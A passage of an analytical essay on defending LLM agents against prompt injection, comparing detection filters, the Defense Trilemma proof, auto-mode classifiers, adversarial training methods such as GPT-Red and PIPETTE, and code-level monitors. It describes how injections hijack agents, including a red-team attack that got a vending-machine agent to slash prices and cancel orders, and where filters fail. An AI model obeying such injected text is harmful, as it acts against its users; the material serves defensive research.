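The prompt-based defences never interrupted a task, but they stopped few attacks. Delimiters raised the success rate of urgent orders on GPT-4o from 33% to 49%. Repeating the user's request is probably still worthwhile, because all three models completed more ordinary tasks with it.

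MELON, which looks for tool calls that would occur even without the user's request, reduced the attack success rate to 1.67%. But under attack, the agent completed only 41% of users' tasks, compared with 58% when it had no defence. If a filter stops the task when it detects an attack, someone who can't get the agent to forward mail could still prevent it from paying Acme by planting an obvious injection in an email.

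Because most tasks involve no attack, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms for every real attack. If attackers targeted one task in every 1,000, then at the rates in the table the DeBERTa detector would intervene in about 640 ordinary tasks for every attack, Task Shield in about 124 and AgentSentry in about 41. Users who get that many false alarms are likely to switch the filter off or stop reading its warnings.

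The designers of one of the competing systems made these comparisons, and they had every reason to tune their own system carefully. The averages also combine groups of very different sizes. The percentages fit totals of 665, 140 and 144 cases, which match the sizes of particular AgentDojo environments. The urgent orders seem to have run only in the workspace and Slack, the imitation documentation only in travel, and the terse commands only in banking. If so, the average gives 144 banking cases the same weight as 665 others, and nobody can tell whether a form of attack did well because of its wording or its environment.

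### Repairing the input instead of stopping the task

AgentSentry tests whether a proposed action depends on suspicious text. After each tool result, and before the next action, it replays the agent's decision without running any tools. In one replay, it replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the retrieved text is trying to control the agent, and has the model quote any passage that does. It then deletes those passages and replays the decision with the original request.

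Let $x$ be the user's request, $r$ the tool result and $r'$ the cleaned version. If the agent has proposed action $a$, the main score is

$$S=\hat p(a\mid x,r)-\hat p(a\mid x,r'),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of replays that produce exactly the same tool call. AgentSentry used one replay of each kind, so both terms are 0 or 1. In case A, the agent that has read the full invoice email proposes to fetch the user's recent mail. With the planted paragraph removed, it proposes to pay Acme. The original action has disappeared, so $S=1$. If the fixed question also exposed an attempt to take control, AgentSentry drops the action and continues from the cleaned email. The system also watches for a gradual change over three successive tool results, since some injections take effect only later.

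No attack succeeded in the 949 cases on any of the three models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% for attacks like these. They also tested a version with the same detection that stopped the task at every alarm. On 560 workspace cases, this version also let no attack through, but it completed only 55% of users' tasks, compared with 92% with the repair step. The repair step therefore saved 207 tasks without letting any attack through. However, ordinary tasks took an average of 38 seconds instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens.

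AgentSentry did less well when the injected text had to persist through longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 36 attack variants aimed at AgentSentry's mechanisms. Nineteen of these worked on an undefended agent, and two worked against AgentSentry. Those two presented a false recipient as a plausible fact and contained no instruction.

That is case B with a recipient in place of an account number. Testing whether the payment depends on the invoice can't help, because a genuine payment depends on it too. Zhang and colleagues write that the replay "does not adjudicate the truth of a plausible field value". They exclude malicious tool descriptions from their threat model, so AgentSentry's results don't show whether it works in case C.

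### The defence trilemma

A better filter might avoid some of these errors. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wrapper, a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it, can't avoid all of them.

Let $X$ be the space of possible prompts, and let $f(x)$ score how far the model's response to prompt $x$ departs from safe behaviour. A prompt is safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The wrapper $D$ turns each prompt into another prompt. An ideal wrapper would have three properties:

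- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so $D(x)=x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt.

By the theorem, no wrapper can have all three if $f$ is continuous, $X$ is connected (in one piece), and some prompts are safe while others score above the threshold.

The interval $[0,1]$ gives the simplest example. Let $f(x)=x$ and $\tau=0.5$, so that the safe prompts are the numbers below 0.5. The wrapper has to leave these alone, which means that $D(0.4)=0.4$, $D(0.49)=0.49$ and $D(0.499)=0.499$. Since $D$ is continuous, its value at 0.5 must be the limit of these values:

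$$D(0.5)=\lim_{x\to 0.5^-}D(x)=\lim_{x\to 0.5^-}x=0.5.$$

So $f(D(0.5))=0.5$, which is not below the threshold, and the wrapper is incomplete.

The general proof uses the same idea:

1. Call a prompt fixed if the wrapper leaves it unchanged. Because $D$ is continuous, any prompt that fixed prompts approach arbitrarily closely is also fixed. (This requires a mild technical condition, that any two different prompts have separate neighbourhoods.)
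2. Every safe prompt is fixed, so every prompt on the edge of the safe region is fixed too.
3. At least one edge point $z$ lies outside the safe region. Because $f$ is continuous, every safe prompt has some room around it that is also safe. If the region also included its whole edge, it would be a separate piece of $X$, but $X$ is in one piece.
4. Safe prompts come arbitrarily close to $z$, so $f(z)\le\tau$. But $z$ isn't safe, so $f(z)\ge\tau$. Therefore $f(z)=\tau$.
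5. By step 2, $D(z)=z$. So $f(D(z))=\tau$, and $D$ is incomplete.

The proof is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. But the failure it guarantees can be tiny. In the example, a wrapper could leave every number below 0.5 alone and replace every other $x$ with $1-x$. This wrapper is continuous, and it turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 1 into 0. Every prompt above the threshold becomes safe, and the only failure is at 0.5. A wrapper that replaced $x$ with the smaller of $x$ and 0.49 would have no failures at all. It would alter only the safe prompts between 0.49 and 0.5, and by less than 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal, the theorem is true but the failure does no damage.

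They also prove a stronger result, which gives conditions for a whole region of prompts to stay unsafe. Suppose the wrapper never increases the distance between two prompts by more than a factor of $K$, and write $d$ for the distance from $x$ to the fixed point $z$. Then $D(x)$ is at most $Kd$ from $z$, so it is at most $(K+1)d$ from $x$. If the score changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewrite, the wrapper can lower the score by no more than $\ell(K+1)d$. A prompt therefore remains unsafe whenever

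$$f(x)>\tau+\ell(K+1)d.$$

This requires the score to rise steeply towards the unsafe region but change slowly in the direction the wrapper moves prompts. This can't happen in the example, which has only one direction.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the result on GPT-3.5-turbo, using a grid of prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. They built a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost parallel to the edge of the safe region. The theorem predicted that three cells of the grid would remain unsafe, and all three did. In total, 68 of the 82 cells remained unsafe, which is unsurprising because the wrapper barely moved prompts towards safety. Another wrapper, which could move prompts by up to eight cells, left none unsafe, but the theorem didn't apply to it because it wasn't continuous.

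### Filters that reject input

The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that rejects suspicious input. On the interval, such a filter would pass every number below 0.5 unchanged and reject the rest. Safe prompts would get through and unsafe ones would never reach the model, but the filter would not be continuous, since it passes 0.499 and rejects 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject input and filters on the model's output, so the theorem doesn't cover the DeBERTa detector, Task Shield or other checks on tool calls. It is most relevant to filters that clean up text, but even these usually delete whole words or sentences, which is not a continuous change.

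A filter loses very little by giving up continuity. A bank's software refuses a payment one penny over the limit, and nobody minds that it accepts one just below. Text is also made of separate characters, so there is no continuous path from one email to another.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore offer a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must map two different prompts to the same one. If $u$ is unsafe, $D(u)$ must be safe, and the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, so it maps both $u$ and $D(u)$ to $D(u)$. This loses information, but a filter is meant to remove the attacker's text. In practice, the result only means that anyone who wants to log or investigate attacks has to do so before the filter removes the evidence.

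So the trilemma doesn't show that filtering must fail. A filter that rejects inputs could be perfect if it could identify exactly which ones were unsafe, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard that is. Real filters can only estimate which inputs are unsafe, and adaptive attackers search for inputs that they misclassify.

Case B shows a more serious limit, which also applies to filters that reject input. Suppose Acme changes banks and emails its new account number, while a thief sends the same message with a different number. Both emails have the right format, and neither contains a suspicious instruction. A filter that has only the text, and no record of who owns the accounts, can't tell which is genuine. It must either block Acme's notice or accept the thief's.

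### Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards on

The best published results for filtering are in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 environments that it had kept out of training, using attacks by professional red-teamers. Each attacker had ten attempts per scenario, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. In half of the tests, the agent ran in auto mode, which uses probes to inspect tool results for injected instructions and a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls.

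| Model, with extended thinking | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, with or without extended thinking. The results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are better evidence of the filters' effect. Attackers breached more than half of the scenarios on each model without safeguards and almost none with them, so the filters must have stopped many attacks that would otherwise have worked. Filtering can clearly do better than detectors as weak as DeBERTa.

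Filters have improved quickly, too. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with a newer set. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported a worse result for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

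Zero breaches in 129 is compatible with a true breach rate of a little over 2% for similar scenarios. The system card describes attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but they may not have refined them against auto mode. The browser results also don't include a false-positive rate. Anthropic argues that the test is otherwise generous to attackers, because real attackers wouldn't know the details of the agent they were targeting and would risk detection with each attempt.

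The probes achieved less on their own. In coding environments, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It breached Opus 5 in 13 scenarios without safeguards and in four with probes. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, attackers breached one scenario in 14 with or without probes. The browser safeguards judged the proposed action as well as the incoming text, which probably explains part of the better result there, although the environments and attacks also differed.

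#### Auto mode in Claude Code

In August, Anthropic also made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for most individual and team plans. Before that, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who approve many requests stop reading them closely, while a sandbox is safer but takes a lot of work to configure.

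Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and secretly replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked only about 5%. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than usual. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt designs that depend on a user to approve each risky action, including the payment in case B.

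The 11% of commands that auto mode missed weren't designed to fool it, but Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied attacks that were. After Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks used to strengthen it. Anthropic warns that these rates don't apply to real traffic, which contains far fewer attacks.

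Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the filter, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against these models without any safeguards. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, whose automatic reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

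Willison quotes an Anthropic employee who joked that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", and says he would love to believe it. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tested three variants five times each.

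According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic's position on Rehberger's report is that auto mode is a convenience feature whose best-effort classifier can't be expected to catch a determined attack made up of individually harmless steps. Anthropic considers the real security boundary to be operating-system isolation together with limits on network access. In its announcement, Anthropic had already said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves. In October, the company nevertheless announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

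Fifteen runs are too few to establish a precise rate, and Rehberger's attack is not a clean test of injection filters. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first presented it as prompt injection but added a correction three days later, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker. The attack exploited the agent's working environment. A probe that looks for planted instructions would have found none, as in case B, and each of the agent's actions looked reasonable on its own.

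In a few runs, Claude noticed the attacker's program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. These false positives were unusually harmful because auto mode had already allowed the program to start.

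## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Unlike a filter, training changes the model itself, making it less likely to follow injected instructions. It adds little overhead when the agent runs, and the agent can still use legitimate content, such as an invoice, from an email that contains an injection. The main change in these methods since 2024 is that laboratories now train other models to generate the attacks used in training, which researchers used to write by hand or from templates.

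### Ranking instructions by source

In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a method for teaching a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and, last, tool results. The model learns to follow instructions from every level unless a lower one conflicts with a higher one, in which case it learns to answer as if the lower one weren't there. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a tool result as a conflict. This simple rule is too strict for an agent that has to follow a software package's installation notes.

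The ranking fits case A well, because the paragraph asking for the user's mail arrives in a tool result, which has the lowest rank. It doesn't affect case B, since an account number isn't an instruction. In case C it could even help the attacker, because a poisoned description in the system message would outrank the user's request.

A model trained on the instruction hierarchy can still follow injected instructions. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B on the hierarchy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of ready-made injection on it in AgentDojo, and these succeeded 47% of the time on average. An adaptive search then hijacked the model in 37 of 40 tasks.

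### Reserved delimiters and preference pairs

Chen, Piet and colleagues presented StruQ at a security conference in 2025. It combines a small change to the application with fine-tuning:

1. The application keeps the instruction and the data separate until the last moment.
2. It joins them with reserved delimiters, special tokens that mark where each part begins, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data.
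3. The researchers fine-tune the model on examples in which some of the data contains an injected instruction. The target answer always responds to the real instruction and ignores the injected one.

Ordinary code does the deletion in step 2, so an attacker can't write a genuine delimiter. This is useful because imitations easily fool models. ChatInject, which imitates chat markers, succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B in 46% of He and colleagues' test cases, more often than any of the other four ready-made attacks. But the model still has to learn what the delimiters mean from the examples in step 3, and an attacker can write something that resembles a new instruction without using a delimiter.

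SecAlign, published by an overlapping team the same year, also shows the model what it should not do. Each training example is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$. Here $x$ is an input that contains an injection, $y_w$ is a response to the user's instruction, and $y_l$ is a response to the injected one. For case A, $x$ would be the user's request and the attacker's email, $y_w$ would pay Acme, and $y_l$ would start collecting the user's mail. The loss is

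$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the good response becomes more likely than it was, relative to the bad one. StruQ's loss only raises the probability of the good response, while SecAlign's also gives the model a reason to lower the probability of the hijacked one.

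Meta SecAlign applies the same approach to Meta's Llama models and gives untrusted input its own role in the chat format. All three methods used training injections that were written by hand or generated from templates. They worked well against similar attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues found with StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

Neither kind of training example helps with case B, because a payment to the false account number would count as a good response. It follows the user's instruction and takes the facts it needs from the data. Training could include poisoned descriptions like the one in case C, but the model would then have to learn which parts of a description are legitimate.

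### Letting a model write the attacks

Adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the templates with an attacking model. For each task, the attacker writes a group of candidate injections, and a program runs the agent on each one. A candidate scores 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. The common training method, GRPO, then compares each score $r$ with the rest of its group:

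$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of six candidates succeed, each success gets about $+1.4$ and each failure about $-0.7$. Training makes texts like the successful ones more likely and texts like the failures less likely.

The developer can train the defending model in the same way. The usual reward is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that refuses to do anything gets 0.

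Since this reward depends on what the agent did, it could in principle teach the agent something about case B. If a payment to the thief counted as a hijacking in a simulated bank, an agent that copied the false number would lose the reward and might learn to check the user's contacts first. If Acme isn't in the contacts, the best it could learn is to ask the user. Developers would have to add such cases deliberately, because benchmarks like AgentDojo contain only planted instructions.

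OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a large-scale version of this method. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied collection of defending models, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. In simplified form, leaving out the reward for finishing the user's task, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\big[S_\theta(x)\big],$$

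where $\pi_\phi$ is the attacker and $S_\theta(x)$ is the chance that text $x$ hijacks the defender. With templates, a defender only has to do well against a fixed collection of texts. Here the collection changes as the defender improves, so old tricks stop earning the attacker anything. The maximum still covers only the attacks that this attacker can find.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios rebuilt from the Gray Swan contest, in which people tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100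 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's examples of places GPT-Red might control include a local file, a web page banner, the body of an email and a tool's output, which covers case A. They don't include tool descriptions.

### More attacks, but not more kinds of attack

A November 2026 study by He and colleagues found that a tool that finds more successful attacks often doesn't give the defender better training material. The study used two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both rely on reinforcement learning. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026, *PISmith*) originally built theirs to test defences, not to supply training data.

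The researchers ran each tool against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo, and kept every injection that worked. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working injections, while PISmith succeeded on 69% and produced 7,132. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks.

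They had chosen these 40 tasks because a ready-made attack had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B on each one, so the results overstate how often ordinary tasks would fail. The tests used ChatInject and two adaptive searches, TAP and a genetic search, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks. It also covers Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning (training the model to copy recorded good behaviour) and a collection from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

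| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In the top row, the larger collection left the model open to attack in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the smaller one. In the other three rows, RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks, and PISmith's collection did better in one of them. With 40 tasks, this is decent evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably help, but not that it does harm.

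The low attack success rates after supervised fine-tuning may partly reflect a loss of general ability. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model completed 15 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 39 before.

He and colleagues think the larger set of attacks contained many rewordings of a few ideas. An attacking model earns the same reward for reusing a trick on another task as for discovering a new one, so training pushes it to repeat whatever works. Both tools include a bonus for variety, but the bonuses measure differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker could earn the bonus by changing capital letters or putting irrelevant text in front of the same trick. PISmith's bonus shrinks once enough attacks succeed.

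To measure variety of strategy, the researchers had an LLM describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. One common strategy is to claim that the user's task is already finished. Another presents the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list. They converted the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix $X$, and looked for 32 basic strategies $D$ that could reproduce them:

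$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}.$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The last term penalises using many strategies at once, so most entries of $\Gamma$ are zero.

Another LLM then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies each tool had found so far explained ChatInject attacks that neither tool had produced. If a tool kept finding useful new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model. PISmith's score stayed flat or gradually fell after the first 50 training steps.

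The diagnosis is plausible, but the measurement is rough. Adding attacks to a collection shouldn't make it explain less, so PISmith's falling score must come partly from the method. He et al. suggest that repeated attacks may crowd rarer ones out of the 32 strategies. They haven't checked the LLM's grades against human judgements, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause. A cleaner experiment would train on the same number of attacks from each tool.

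### PIPETTE's own results

PIPETTE gives its attacker extra reward for new strategies. Only successful attacks receive this bonus, which is $1-E$, where $E$ is the score for how well the known strategies explain the injection. Every 25 steps, the system adds the new strategies to its list, so repeating them no longer earns the bonus. The explanation score on ChatInject rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on the Llama model.

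This attacker also collected the most injections on both models (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), and training on them gave the lowest hijacking rate in every row of the table. So a large set of injections can be good training material if it is varied, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

The defending half of PIPETTE addresses the loss of ordinary ability. A single reward for a whole task gives 0 both to an agent that stopped unnecessarily and to one that forwarded the user's mail, so PIPETTE adds more specific feedback.

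This training teaches the model to check in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect the task and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. The model may use data from tool results to pursue that goal, but may not adopt a new goal from them.

PIPETTE also scores each word or piece of a word, $y_j$, that the model produces on an attacked task:

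$$r(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^-,y_{<j})}.$$

$H$ is everything in the context, including the injection, and $y_{<j}$ is what the model has written so far. Both hints quote the injection, but $z^+$ tells the model to ignore it and $z^-$ tells the model to obey it. If a token is more likely after $z^+$ than after $z^-$, its score is positive and training encourages it. The developer can write these hints because the developer knows exactly which text is the attack during training.

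On ChatInject, most of the protection came from the plain reward. Reinforcement learning with this reward on PIPETTE's attacks reduced the attack success rate from 46.2% on the undefended Qwen3-4B to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token scores reduced it further to 1.4%, but they mainly made the agent more useful, raising the share of users' tasks it completed under attack from 45% to 58%.

The next table compares the full system with other trained models under the two adaptive searches. SecOPD trains a model to imitate a teacher that sees a clean version of the same tool results.

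| Model | Training against injection | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
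| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE cut the hijacking rate sharply on every model and barely reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Neither Meta SecAlign nor SecOPD achieved both. PIPETTE's worst result, 10%, is four tasks out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

The attackers were also fairly weak. Both searches used a model with 4 billion parameters to write the attacks, even against defenders several times larger. Nasr and colleagues' search, which had a bigger budget, succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, while a search of the same type here succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Part of the difference may be that the Llama model is too weak to carry out many attacks, since attacks on even the undefended version succeeded in only 17.5% of tasks. A larger budget might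 raise the attack success rates, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

They also ran only one round, collecting attacks on the original model and then training it. They would have missed any weakness that appeared during that training, unlike in OpenAI's version, where the attacker and defenders improve together. The training and test benchmarks have no tasks in common, but they aren't fully independent because they share some tools and some similar attacker goals, such as moving money to the attacker's account.

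PIPETTE targets case A. Its second check would accept the false account number in case B, because the user authorised the payment and a tool result is allowed to supply the data for it. He et al. assume that the attacker can change only what tools return, so the model is not trained on case C.

### The case that training is winning

The best evidence that training works is that newer models resist injection better even without filters around them. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, human attackers who could adapt their attacks breached 81 of 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 against its successor, Opus 5. Gray Swan's test shows a smaller drop over the same generation, with the attack success rate after 15 attempts falling from 5.5% to 2.0%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

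OpenAI has used increasingly strong attacking models to train each release since GPT-5.3. An early attacking model found a type of injection that imitates the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It fails on 0.05% of direct injections from the attacking model GPT-Red. OpenAI says the training hasn't reduced the model's ordinary abilities or made it refuse more legitimate requests.

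The latest scores are also high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card for the models it released to ChatGPT users in October. According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect injection and GPT-6 Luna, the free version, scored 95.80%. On instruction hierarchy tests, they scored 99.99% and 99.79%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, may be even harder to attack. PromptArmor says its own benchmark is the only known one in which any attack on that model succeeded.

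Comparing model generations doesn't isolate the effect of injection training, because a new model also differs from the old one in many other ways. PIPETTE avoids this problem by starting from the same model each time, and it still gets a large reduction on a budget a university can afford. If such gains continue, attackers may need access to the strongest models just to find an attack that works, as Kurakin and colleagues' swarm already did against Gemini 4 Argon.

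### A learned tendency is not a guarantee

However, attackers can try attacks other than those used to measure a low success rate. In December 2025, in a post about protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It wrote this seven months before announcing GPT-Red, so it wasn't assessing the newer training. But OpenAI didn't retract the statement in the GPT-Red announcement, and it still plans to combine the method with human testing, further safeguards and live monitoring.

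GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be far more resistant to GPT-Red, the attacker it trained against, than to others. It resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it failed in about a third of cases both in PromptArmor's benchmark and in the near-target test of *On Task, Off Track*. These tests differ in the number of attempts and in what counts as success, and OpenAI's figure for GPT-Red excludes indirect injections. Even so, the failure rates differ by a factor of several hundred, which is hard to explain by scoring rules alone.

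The same caution applies to GPT-6 Sol. The report says that OpenAI used its GPT-Red method both in these tests and in the adversarial training, so the 97.13% figure may partly measure the model's familiarity with that method. The report also says that the newer models are better at recognising tests and sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An agent that made this mistake in real use might ignore a genuine error message from the bank.

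Resistance to prompt injection doesn't always carry over from one setting to another. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in one restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In browser tests, attackers still succeeded against it in more than half of the scenarios when it had no safeguards.

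A defender of training could point out that banks rely on ciphers nobody has proved unbreakable, because experts have spent decades trying to break them in public. The comparison is fair, but for now it favours the sceptics. A cipher stays the same for decades, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so that evidence has to be gathered again for each new model. People have also kept finding successful attacks on the current ones.

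### Results that would count against each side

The optimists' view would be weaker if models stopped improving against attackers of their own generation. If Gemini 4 Argon's successors, with the same budget, attacked themselves as successfully as it attacked itself in Kurakin and colleagues' test, training would only be keeping pace with attackers, even if attack success rates fell sharply on older tests. The view would also be weaker if new training made familiar attacks succeed less often, but poisoned descriptions and near-target goals worked as often as before.

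The sceptics should expect training to generalise poorly to attacks it didn't include. A developer could test this by leaving every poisoned tool description out of training, then using an adaptive search to attack the model through tool descriptions. If the model resisted these attacks as well as it resists instructions planted in emails, it would have learned something more general than how to recognise the attacks in its training data.

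Ye and colleagues' experiment with role tags is one way to look for this inside the model. If a newer model's internal state and behaviour both followed the tag regardless of the text's style, the claim that models only recognise familiar attacks would be much weaker.

The most persuasive result would be a public challenge with a large prize, in which anyone could practise on an exact copy of an unfiltered agent for a year and nobody hijacked it. That wouldn't prove that no text could hijack the agent, but the lack of proof would matter much less in practice. The challenge would have to include false facts, as in case B, as well as planted instructions.

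## Defences that restrict the agent from outside the model

Filtering and training both depend on a model judging text correctly. Other defences use ordinary code to restrict what the agent can do, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

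A defence of this kind can offer a guarantee. If the code forbids an action, then $S(x)=0$ for that action whatever text $x$ the attacker writes, because the code's decision doesn't depend on how the text affects the model. But the guarantee covers only the actions the code forbids, and it fails if the code has a bug or the wrong information about where a piece of data came from.

### What happens to a single tool call

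A reference monitor is a small non-LLM component that must approve every tool call before it runs. If the model emits a call to pay £900 to account 1234, the monitor compares the tool's name and arguments with its rules, then passes the call on or refuses it.

Capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, make the rules more specific. The monitor checks for a permission that covers the particular call, such as one payment of up to £1,000 to Acme. Without such a permission, the call fails, even though the agent has a payment tool.

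Taint tracking lets the monitor check where a tool call's arguments came from. Code labels every value as it enters the system and copies the label to anything computed from that value. If account number 1234 came from a stranger's email, its label shows this, and the monitor can block the payment. Without the label, the monitor would have only the number, which doesn't show who supplied it.

### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

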